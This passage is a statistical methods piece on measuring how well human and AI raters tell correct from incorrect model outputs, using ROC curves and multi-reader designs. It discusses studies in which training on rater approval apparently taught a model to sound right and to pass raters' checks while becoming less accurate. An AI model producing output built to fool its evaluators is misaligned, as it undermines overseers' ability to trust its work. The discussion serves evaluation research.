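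Chandna and colleagues argue that the training was unrealistic. The question-answering model saw extracts so short during training that 86 to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't see the passage. This made it hard for the model to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the original flaws, the newer model learned little, but unlike the original model, it didn't gain reward while losing accuracy, so the change of model also mattered.

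The critics didn't repeat the human ratings, so the false-alarm rates still describe how people judged these particular outputs. But the criticism weakens the inference that ordinary training on approval would produce such outputs.

### A bonus that rewards certainty

The programming raters' pay depended on their confidence and whether their verdict was correct. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Answering "unsure" earned $2.

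If a rater thinks a verdict has a probability p of being right, full confidence earns 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars on average, and 75% confidence earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Full confidence pays more whenever p is above 1/6. The verdict that the rater thinks more likely has a p of at least 1/2, so a rater who wants to maximise expected pay should always claim to be certain. Even on a coin toss, full confidence earns $5 on average, compared with $2 for admitting to being unsure. If all the raters had worked this out, every rating would have been 0 or 100%, and the ROC curve would have had a single point.

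The raters clearly didn't all do this, since they used the 75% level. But some may have chosen ratings to maximize their pay while others reported their real confidence, and pooling the two groups would distort the curve. Wen and colleagues say they deliberately discouraged the 50% answer, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

A quadratic payment rule removes the incentive to exaggerate. The table compares the study's payments with a rule that pays $9 minus $8 times the squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong).

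| Rule and stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay if p = 0.5 | If p = 0.75 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, 100% | $9.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 | $8.20 |
| Study, 75% | $4.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $3.50 | $3.80 |
| Study, unsure | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Quadratic, 100% | $9.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 | $8.20 |
| Quadratic, 75% | $8.50 | $4.50 | $6.50 | $7.50 | $8.10 |
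| Quadratic, unsure | $7.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |

Under the quadratic rule, "unsure" pays the most when p is below 0.625, 75% confidence pays the most from 0.625 to 0.875, and full confidence pays the most above 0.875. But paying $7 for "unsure" gives people a reason to skip the work, which the study's rule was designed to prevent. A simpler option is to pay for right verdicts and ignore confidence, since a curve needs only the order of the ratings. The question-answering raters earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one whatever their confidence, so their ratings are the better candidates for a curve.

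### How unit tests made detection nearly all-or-none

In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that raters relied heavily on their own short tests, averaging 2.4 per program. To match this, the researchers rewarded a program in training if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

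The raters' verdicts depended a good deal on whether a program passed a few easy tests, which is close to all-or-none detection. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one pair of incorrect programs for the same problem, the original model's program was easier to identify as incorrect, even though it passed 58.3% of the full test set and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The original model's program had a clear structure and often failed the first test.

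In the mixture model's terms, training seems to have lowered r, the chance that a rater detects a bug outright. Raters put in at least as much effort on the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds per program compared with 540 before training, and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, so the graded impressions of raters who found no bug may have become less informative too.

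The study's test logs could help separate the two effects, because they would give a direct estimate of r before and after training. Wen and colleagues measured how many tests raters wrote and how much the tests differed, so they must have recorded the tests. They also found a few people who fed programs badly formatted input and then declared the programs wrong. These false detections would have lowered the hit rate if the researchers hadn't dropped those people after the trial round.

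### Confidence in chatbot answers

The best public data for fitting a slope come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the model's own confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Two groups judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023), and a third judged short answers that a small version of GPT-4o (2024) gave to trivia questions. Each person judged 40 answers, and 50 to 63% of the answers in each question set were correct.

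| Model | People | Average AUC of people's ratings | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 39 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 0.592 | 0.781 |

If the evidence is normally distributed, people's areas under the ROC curve correspond to a d_a of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the models' to about 0.9 to 1.1. So the models' internal probabilities contained much more information about correctness than people got from reading the explanations. These people had little knowledge of their own about the questions. When they chose answers themselves in the multiple-choice experiments, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model.

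Steyvers and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each person and then averaged, so differences in leniency between people don't lower the average. With only 40 answers per person, one person's AUC has a standard error of about 0.09. The average over 41 people has a standard error of about 0.014, but a slope estimated for one person would be too imprecise to be of much use.

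The printed formula for the AUC counts tied pairs as zero instead of one half. Applied to the 400-rating table, it gives 0.675 instead of 0.768. It also lowers the chance level. If 20% of pairs are tied, a person with no sensitivity scores 0.40 instead of 0.50.

If the software followed the printed formula, which gives ties no credit, the comparison with models would be unfair to people. People tend to give round numbers, so their ratings often tie, while a model's token probabilities almost never do. If 10% of pairs were tied, giving them half credit would raise a person's score from 0.59 to 0.64 and shrink the gap to the model from 0.16 to 0.11. But Steyvers and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance performance, which is true only if ties get half credit, so the mistake may be only in the formula as printed. The behavioural data are public, so anyone can check.

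Refitting those data with separate effects for people and questions would also give a first estimate of the slope for human raters. The GPT-3.5 group alone made 1,640 ratings, which would put the standard error of the slope at around 0.06 if the ratings were independent. The slope matters even at such low sensitivity because it affects where the fitted curve crosses the diagonal. With a d_a of 0.32, the curve would cross at a false-alarm rate of 93% if the slope were 0.8 and at 7% if it were 1.25, and some raters could easily have cut-offs near those rates.

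### Explanations that raise confidence

In a second set of experiments, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers (more lenient, in signal detection terms) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

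The confidence the model expressed was useful to people when it matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the two matched, and people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the boundaries between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" partly to maximise the AUC on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.694 with the chosen boundaries and 0.649 averaged over all the boundaries they tried.

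Language models are also more willing to accept answers that come with explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models rate answers to questions about images on a four-level scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The models included versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 as well as smaller open models. Each of the 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers appeared both alone and with various explanations.

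Cai and colleagues found that a plain explanation raised the average hit rate from 77% to 87% and the average false-alarm rate from 58% to 70%. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the additional hits offset most of the additional false alarms. The criterion c fell by about 0.4 with plausible explanations, whether plain, step-by-step or deliberately persuasive. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which wasn't clearly different from zero. They conclude that explanations make models more lenient without clearly changing their sensitivity.

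That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on equal variances, because Cai and colleagues merged the four levels into two before calculating d′. If the slope is between 0.5 and 1.5 and stays the same, a fall of 0.39 in c could by itself lower d′ by up to 0.26 or raise it by up to 0.16. The true change behind the 0.04 rise in d′ could therefore be anywhere from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.30. Fitting the unequal-variance model to the original four levels could show whether the conclusion holds.

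A small shift in leniency also can't explain every change in their data. When an explanation was added, 23% of the incorrect answers that a model had rated "definitely incorrect" changed to "definitely correct". With empty filler text instead, 7% did, so random variation explains only part of the change. Explanations apparently raised the ratings of some answers a lot and others hardly at all. If this happens about equally to correct and incorrect answers, d′ can stay about the same while the ranking of individual answers changes a great deal.

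### Debate judges and small samples

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which one is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) collected human judgments of such debates, and Wen and colleagues used evaluations from that study to train their task-specific reward.

Debate ratings are poorly suited to showing whether correct or incorrect outputs look more varied. A natural way to draw the curve treats debates in which answer A is correct as the signal and confidence in A as the rating. If the researcher assigns the labels at random and the judge treats them alike, the two distributions are mirror images, so their variances are equal and the slope is 1. A slope other than 1 would show only that the judge treats A and B differently. This symmetry also makes d′, which assumes equal variances, safer to use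 for debates than for single outputs.

Wen and colleagues' question-answering task also had two possible answers, but the model argued for only one. Ratings of whether the model was right may therefore have unequal variances.

Other human studies have too few ratings per person to plot individual curves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 undergraduates each rated 16 answers to competition-style maths problems, 8 in each of two settings. *Justified or Just Convincing?* used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, to test whether language models could replace human raters. Kappa falls when a model is stricter than the students, even if both would rank the answers the same way. Comparing ROC curves would avoid that problem.

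### Training the rater instead of the model being rated

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, changes how the model rates texts. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, both before and after post-training. The texts stayed the same, so any change in the judgments must come from the rater. In studies of training on approval, by contrast, the outputs change while the raters stay the same.

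Laubrock didn't ask for confidence but read it from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers "AI" and "human". The log of their ratio serves as a continuous rating. From the area under the resulting curve, Laubrock calculated

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

If the evidence is normally distributed, this measure is d_a, which doesn't require equal variances as the d′ from a single cut-off does. A continuous rating produces few ties, so the trapezoidal rule hardly underestimates the AUC.

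Verdicts alone would have been nearly useless here, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. OLMo 2 labeled 89% of short chat messages as AI-written when the prompt listed the two options in one order, and none when the order was reversed. In a pilot with commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 16% of AI-written messages as AI-written, but its confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt.

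Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Several d′ values were below zero, meaning the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the drop came in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example answers. The later preference-based stages added little, so training on preferences was probably not the main cause of the drop.

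Judging whether statements are true is closer to rating model outputs, and on this task the results were the opposite. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training raised d′ from 0.80 to 3.10 for OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 for Apertus. A d′ of 4.54 is the highest that 748 pairs of statements allow, so the true value could be higher. Two other models were already perfect before post-training, and one of them got slightly worse. On ordinary statements about various facts, d′ rose for four models and fell for two, mostly by less than 0.35. Post-training therefore does not consistently make a model a better or worse rater.

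Laubrock also tested whether the criterion can change while sensitivity (d′) stays the same, as signal detection theory assumes. Telling a model that 80% rather than 20% of the texts were AI-written shifted the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it couldn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The assumption holds roughly, but changes of this size matter when the average training effect is 0.34.

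Given a stated share of correct outputs, five of the six models changed their leniency 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as an ideal observer would after post-training. Telling a model rater this share is therefore likely to change its leniency substantially.

In a final experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's training. Its d′ rose to 4.28 on new texts of the same kind, 2.18 on local newspaper articles and 1.39 on textbook summaries. On short chat messages it was −0.58, which is below chance, because the features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chat. A rater trained and tested on one kind of output may therefore do worse than chance on another.

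### Planted errors and a model's own mistakes

The choice of incorrect outputs can matter as much as the choice of rater. In the experiments with three small models described earlier, Cacioli also gave each model trivia questions with four possible answers. The tuned version of Llama 3 preferred the correct answer 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.31. But when the same model's confidence was used to separate its own right answers from its wrong ones, d_a was only 1.39.

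Cacioli points out that scores near 100% make the first figure imprecise. There is also reason to expect a real gap, because choosing among four answers to one question removes differences in difficulty between questions. The experimenter also supplied the wrong options, whereas the model's own mistakes are answers it was likely to give. Human raters may likewise find planted errors easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, especially after training has removed the model's more obvious ones.

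The sampling temperature also changes which mistakes a model makes. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, accuracy fell in every model, and the base version of Llama 3 went from 59% to 34% correct. Yet the AUC of the tuned Llama 3 rose from 0.74 to 0.81, which means that its right and wrong answers became easier to separate by their probabilities.

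## Comparing raters' accuracy across training conditions

To find out whether training changed raters' sensitivity, leniency or both, a researcher with graded ratings from each condition can test whether a single ROC curve fits both conditions.

### Fitting one curve or two

In this example, the 400-rating table represents the condition before training. The table below adds invented ratings, made after training, of another 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs. For simplicity, the correct outputs have the same distribution of ratings in both conditions.

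| Level | Correct outputs, before and after | Incorrect outputs, before | Incorrect outputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 21 | 40 |
| 4 | 72 | 41 | 52 |
| 3 | 41 | 58 | 56 |
| 2 | 11 | 48 | 36 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 16 |

The researcher starts by plotting both sets of points on the same axes and marking the cut-off for approval, here level 4. If only leniency had changed, both sets would lie on the same curve, but in different places. Instead, F at the approval cut-off rises from 31% to 46% while H stays at 73.5%, so the approval point moves straight to the right and the second curve is lower.

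The researcher next fits the unequal-variance model to the 16 free rates in the two tables of ratings, with the same μ and σ for both conditions but separate criteria. Without separate criteria, a change in leniency would worsen the fit of the shared curve. The researcher then lets μ differ between conditions, and finally σ as well.

| Model | Parameters | Degrees of freedom | G² |
|---|---|---|---|
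| One curve, separate criteria | 10 | 6 | about 8 |
| Two curves with the same slope | 11 | 5 | less than 0.2 |
| Two curves with different slopes | 12 | 4 | less than 0.2 |

Letting μ differ reduces G² by about 8, more than the 5% limit of 3.84 for one degree of freedom (p ≈ 0.005), so sensitivity has changed. Also letting the slopes differ hardly improves the fit. As with the test of equal variance, a test of overall fit alone would have missed the change, because its limit, with six degrees of freedom, is 12.6.

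If one curve had been enough, the researcher could have tested for a change in leniency by also forcing the criteria to be equal. In the example, the report should say that d_a fell from about 1.1 to 0.7, the fitted area fell from 0.78 to 0.68, and the share of incorrect outputs that raters approve rose from 31% to 46%. Radiologists often report both kinds of result. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, each reader gave every case a continuous rating for the ROC curve and separately decided whether to recall the patient.

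### Leniency when sensitivity has changed too

In the example, the criterion c falls from −0.07 to −0.26, even though raters may not have become more lenient. They rated the correct outputs exactly as before, so the simplest explanation is that their standard stayed the same while incorrect outputs came to look 0.4 standard deviations better. This would lower c because c measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two means, and that midpoint would move up. The ratings would be the same if raters had relaxed their standard while correct outputs came to look worse. A report should therefore give H and F as well as c.

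Researchers can design the study to narrow down why leniency differs between conditions. If raters see outputs from both conditions in random order, without knowing which version of the model wrote them, any difference in leniency must come from the outputs. If the conditions need separate sessions, researchers can include the same set of outputs from a third source in both. A change in the ratings of that set would suggest that the raters' standard changed between sessions.

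### Whether to share the slope

Using the same slope for both conditions makes the comparison a little more precise. In the example, it reduces the standard error of the difference in μ from 0.16 to 0.14. The gain is larger when there are few ratings, which is one reason to average the slopes, as Levi and colleagues did.

But training may change the slope, and a study of this size could easily miss the change. The difference between two slopes has a standard error of about 0.19. If training removed the blatant half of a model's mistakes, as in the earlier example where the slope fell from 1.39 to 1, the test would detect the change only about half the time.

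With at least a few hundred ratings per condition, it seems better to fit separate slopes and use the shared slope as a check. The researcher can also compare the single curve directly with two separate ones. In the example, using two curves again lowers G² by about 8, above the critical value of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. If the slopes clearly differ, the curves cross, and the report should give hit rates at the false-alarm rates that matter in practice.

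### Why pooled ratings overstate certainty

The tests described so far treat all the ratings as independent. The DeLong test, a common test for comparing two AUCs, does too when researchers apply it to pooled ratings. It estimates its standard error from how much the share of correctly ordered pairs varies from one output to the next.

Suppose 20 raters judge the same 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs in each condition. Pooling gives 2,000 ratings per condition, and the DeLong standard error for the difference in AUC is about 0.015, so a drop of 0.04 looks convincing (p ≈ 0.01). But ratings of the same output are not independent. If two ratings of the same output have a correlation of 0.3, both within the correct outputs and within the incorrect ones, the true standard error is about 0.039, and chance would often produce a drop that large.

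A rater's general leniency does less harm because it raises the ratings of correct and incorrect outputs together, so its effect partly cancels out. But pooling doesn't account for the fact that raters also differ in sensitivity and in how much training affects it.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. The participants' AUC was 0.76 when the detector was 89% accurate and 0.57 when it was 54% accurate. The DeLong test gave a statistic of 11.23 with 3,692.5 degrees of freedom. Each person judged ten accounts, so the degrees of freedom imply that the sample size used in the test was the number of ratings, not the number of people. The difference would still be significant after correcting for this,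 because the statistic would be about 3.5 even if each person's ten ratings contained no more information than one. For their main analysis, Loconte and colleagues used a model with separate effects for people and accounts.

### Multi-reader methods from radiology

Radiologists face the same problem when several readers judge scans from two imaging devices. Their multi-reader multi-case methods let them generalize to readers and patients outside the study. In studies of model outputs, the raters correspond to the readers, the training conditions to the devices, and the outputs to the cases.

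A simple approach, described in *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (2012), is to calculate each reader's (here, rater's) AUC for both devices (here, training conditions), take the difference and average it over readers. A t-test on these differences treats the raters, but not the outputs, as a sample. It can show that other raters would probably find the same outputs harder to judge, but not that they would find new outputs from the same model harder.

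The Obuchowski–Rockette method also starts from each rater's AUC in each condition, but allows for the fact that raters who judge the same outputs share some of their errors. With J raters, the test statistic is

F = MS(condition) / [MS(rater × condition) + J × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

F here is the usual statistic from analysis of variance, not the false-alarm rate. The two mean squares (MS) measure how much the AUC varies between conditions and how much that change varies between raters. Cov₂ is the covariance between the errors of two raters in the same condition, and Cov₃ is the covariance between the errors of two raters in different conditions. If raters tend to misjudge the same outputs, Cov₂ is large, so a given difference between conditions gives a smaller F. The method sets the last term to zero if its estimate is negative.

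The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method leaves out one output at a time and recalculates the AUC. With N outputs, each output's "pseudovalue" is N times the full AUC minus (N − 1) times the AUC without that output. The researcher then runs an analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, with raters and outputs as random effects. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that calculates sample sizes for both methods, which Hillis and colleagues had earlier unified.

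In the standard radiology design, whether a patient has the disease doesn't depend on which device takes the image. Training, however, can change whether a model answers a prompt correctly, so researchers should use a version of these methods in which each condition has its own cases.

### A bootstrap over raters and prompts

A bootstrap is easier to adapt to an unusual design. The researcher draws raters at random from the study with replacement, so a rater drawn twice counts twice, and draws prompts the same way. The researcher then recalculates the difference in AUC or d_a from the selected raters' ratings of the selected prompts, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

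Resampling prompts is better than resampling single outputs, because the two versions' outputs for the same prompt tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge. If each rater saw only one condition, the researcher resamples raters separately for each condition. Resampling both raters and prompts tends to make the interval somewhat too wide, because it counts the noise in individual ratings more than once. With only a handful of raters, the researcher can't learn much about other raters from any bootstrap.

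### How many raters and outputs

According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, 4 to 10 radiologists in a typical radiology study rate 25 to 100 diseased cases and a similar number of healthy ones. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers. The mammography study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 17 radiologists and 500 cases.

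Adding cases and adding readers reduce different errors. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* gives an example in which doubling the cases halves the error variance of each reader's AUC but leaves the differences between readers unchanged.

The last column of the table below shows roughly the smallest change in AUC that a study of model outputs would detect 80% of the time. The table assumes an AUC near 0.77, a correlation of 0.3 between two raters' errors when they judge the same outputs, and a standard deviation of 0.03 across raters in the true change in AUC.

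| Raters | Outputs of each kind per rater, in each condition | Same outputs for all raters | Standard error of the change | Detectable change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | yes | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 50 | yes | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 200 | yes | 0.023 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 50 | no | 0.012 | 0.03 |

Increasing the number of raters from 10 to 40 hardly reduces the standard error if they all judge the same outputs. Giving each of the 40 raters different outputs reduces it by more than two thirds with the same number of ratings. Radiologists can seldom do this because scans with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce. A model can easily produce thousands of outputs, but researchers still need a reliable way to mark them.

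### A precedent from fake-news games

Psychologists have had a similar problem with games that teach people to spot fake news. In Bad News, players act as a fake-news creator and learn six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! is a shorter game about COVID-19. In the original studies, people rated headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing. The researchers mostly compared average ratings and concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation.

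Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five of these papers. For each person, they calculated the trapezoidal AUC and a bias index from −1 (lenient) to +1 (strict). The table shows some of their results. Its last row comes from a dataset that Higham and colleagues examined in their paper on average ratings.

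| Game and year of the original study | People | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris (control group), 2020 | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Bad News, 2022 | 1,216 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

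In the 2022 data, people clearly became stricter, but the AUC hardly changed (p = 0.45). The original researchers had inferred better discernment because ratings of false headlines fell more than ratings of true ones. Across the experiments in the 2023 reanalysis, the AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations after the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that was not significant. Bias rose significantly more after the games (0.57 standard deviations) than in the control groups (0.16).

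The evidence that raters responded more strictly is better than the evidence that their accuracy did not improve. The difference in AUC gains was 0.08 standard deviations with a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.38 and a moderate benefit is still possible.

The clearest gain in the 2019 study may have come from the choice of headlines. The two true ones were about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's exit from the European Union, which nearly everyone already knew about, while the researchers had made up the false ones. If the game made people more sceptical in general, ratings could have fallen only for the unfamiliar headlines. A study of model outputs would have the same problem if nobody doubted the correct outputs because they were so plainly correct.

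As with belief bias, we can't tell from the ratings whether the game raised people's standards or made all headlines seem less true, a limit that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham acknowledge. In most of the studies, false headlines also greatly outnumbered true ones, so people may have learned during the first test to expect falsehoods in the second. Raters who judge two versions of a model in separate sessions could likewise adapt to how often each version is wrong.

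### Follow-up studies of the games

Iyengar, Gupta and Priya found a much larger gain in AUC, of 0.45 standard deviations, in an Indian study of 1,002 people. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so AUC may have risen because the second set was easier. In a study of Go Viral!, AUC also rose on new headlines a week later, but it rose just as clearly among people who had played Tetris.

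Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, accepted for publication in 2026) ran a preregistered follow-up with 150 people of Indian nationality. They used the same headlines but reversed the order of the two sets for about half the participants. Neither the AUC nor the bias index changed significantly. Participants who saw the headlines in the original order also showed no gain in AUC, so the order alone doesn't explain the earlier result. The study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one.

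Feedback may help people more than the game alone. Seabrooke and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,558 people by Leder and colleagues (2024), in which players who also did exercises with feedback improved their AUC, though only by 0.06 standard deviations. Players who had only the game did not improve. But in Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, the 282 participants did equally well whether they practiced on true and false headlines with immediate feedback, played Bad News or had no training.

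In a Swedish classroom study without a control group, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after participants played Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues call this effect negligible because it amounts to 0.06 standard deviations. That figure looks too low, since a smaller rise in the 2019 data, from 0.88 to 0.91, amounted to 0.17 standard deviations.

Defenders of the games have replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) fitted a hierarchical signal detection model to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Their team includes Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the original Bad News studies. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people stricter or more lenient overall.

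Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the reply persuasive but notes that all the data come from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more experiments like them doesn't help. Another possible flaw is the small number of headlines. In the 2022 data, each person's AUC came from two true headlines and seven false ones, so even from a very large sample of people we can infer little about how they would judge other headlines.

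Radiologists tend to make the opposite mistake. When they pool readers' hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, their confidence intervals nearly always reflect the number of cases but not the number of readers (*Docs are ROCs*, 2020).

### Matching the outputs

Researchers testing whether a game changes how people judge headlines can show them the same headlines before and after they play. But training a model changes the outputs that raters judge, so the AUC depends on both the raters and the outputs.

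The AUC can fall just because a model has improved. In the earlier example, half the mistakes look three standard deviations worse than correct outputs and half look one standard deviation worse. The AUC is 0.98 for the blatant mistakes, 0.76 for the subtle ones and 0.87 overall. If training corrects all the blatant mistakes and leaves the subtle ones as they were, the model makes half as many mistakes and none has become more convincing, but the AUC falls to 0.76.

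Keeping only the prompts that both versions answered wrongly solves this problem. In the example, it removes the blatant mistakes from both conditions, and raters with the same criterion would have the same false-alarm rate before and after training.

Such matching can discard much of the data. If accuracy rises to 72%, as it did when Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering training, at most 28% of prompts (70 out of 250) can be wrong in both conditions. These are also the hardest prompts, so the results may not hold for the others.

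The matched prompts contain no correct outputs, so they provide a false-alarm rate but no hit rate or AUC. The researcher could take correct outputs from prompts that both versions answered correctly, but those prompts are easier. A rater who could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would then get a good AUC in both conditions, which could hide a real change.

Matching prompts also does not ensure that the mistakes are the same. If a subtle mistake replaces a blatant one on the same prompt, the false-alarm rate rises even if the model is no better at making a given error look correct. Wen and colleagues' two-answer questions avoid part of this problem. When two versions of the model both answer a question incorrectly, they must give the same wrong answer, so only their arguments can differ.

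The researcher can compare AUCs within prompts by sampling from each version until it has produced one correct and one incorrect output for the same prompt. This method excludes any prompt that either version always gets right or always gets wrong. Each rater should see only one of a prompt's four outputs, since seeing another could reveal the answer, and the researcher can rotate the outputs among raters.

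The AUC for the full set of outputs is worth reporting alongside the matched comparison, because users will see the model's natural mix of mistakes. In the example with blatant and subtle mistakes, the full-set AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.76 while the matched AUC stays at 0.76, so the fall is entirely due to the model no longer making blatant mistakes.
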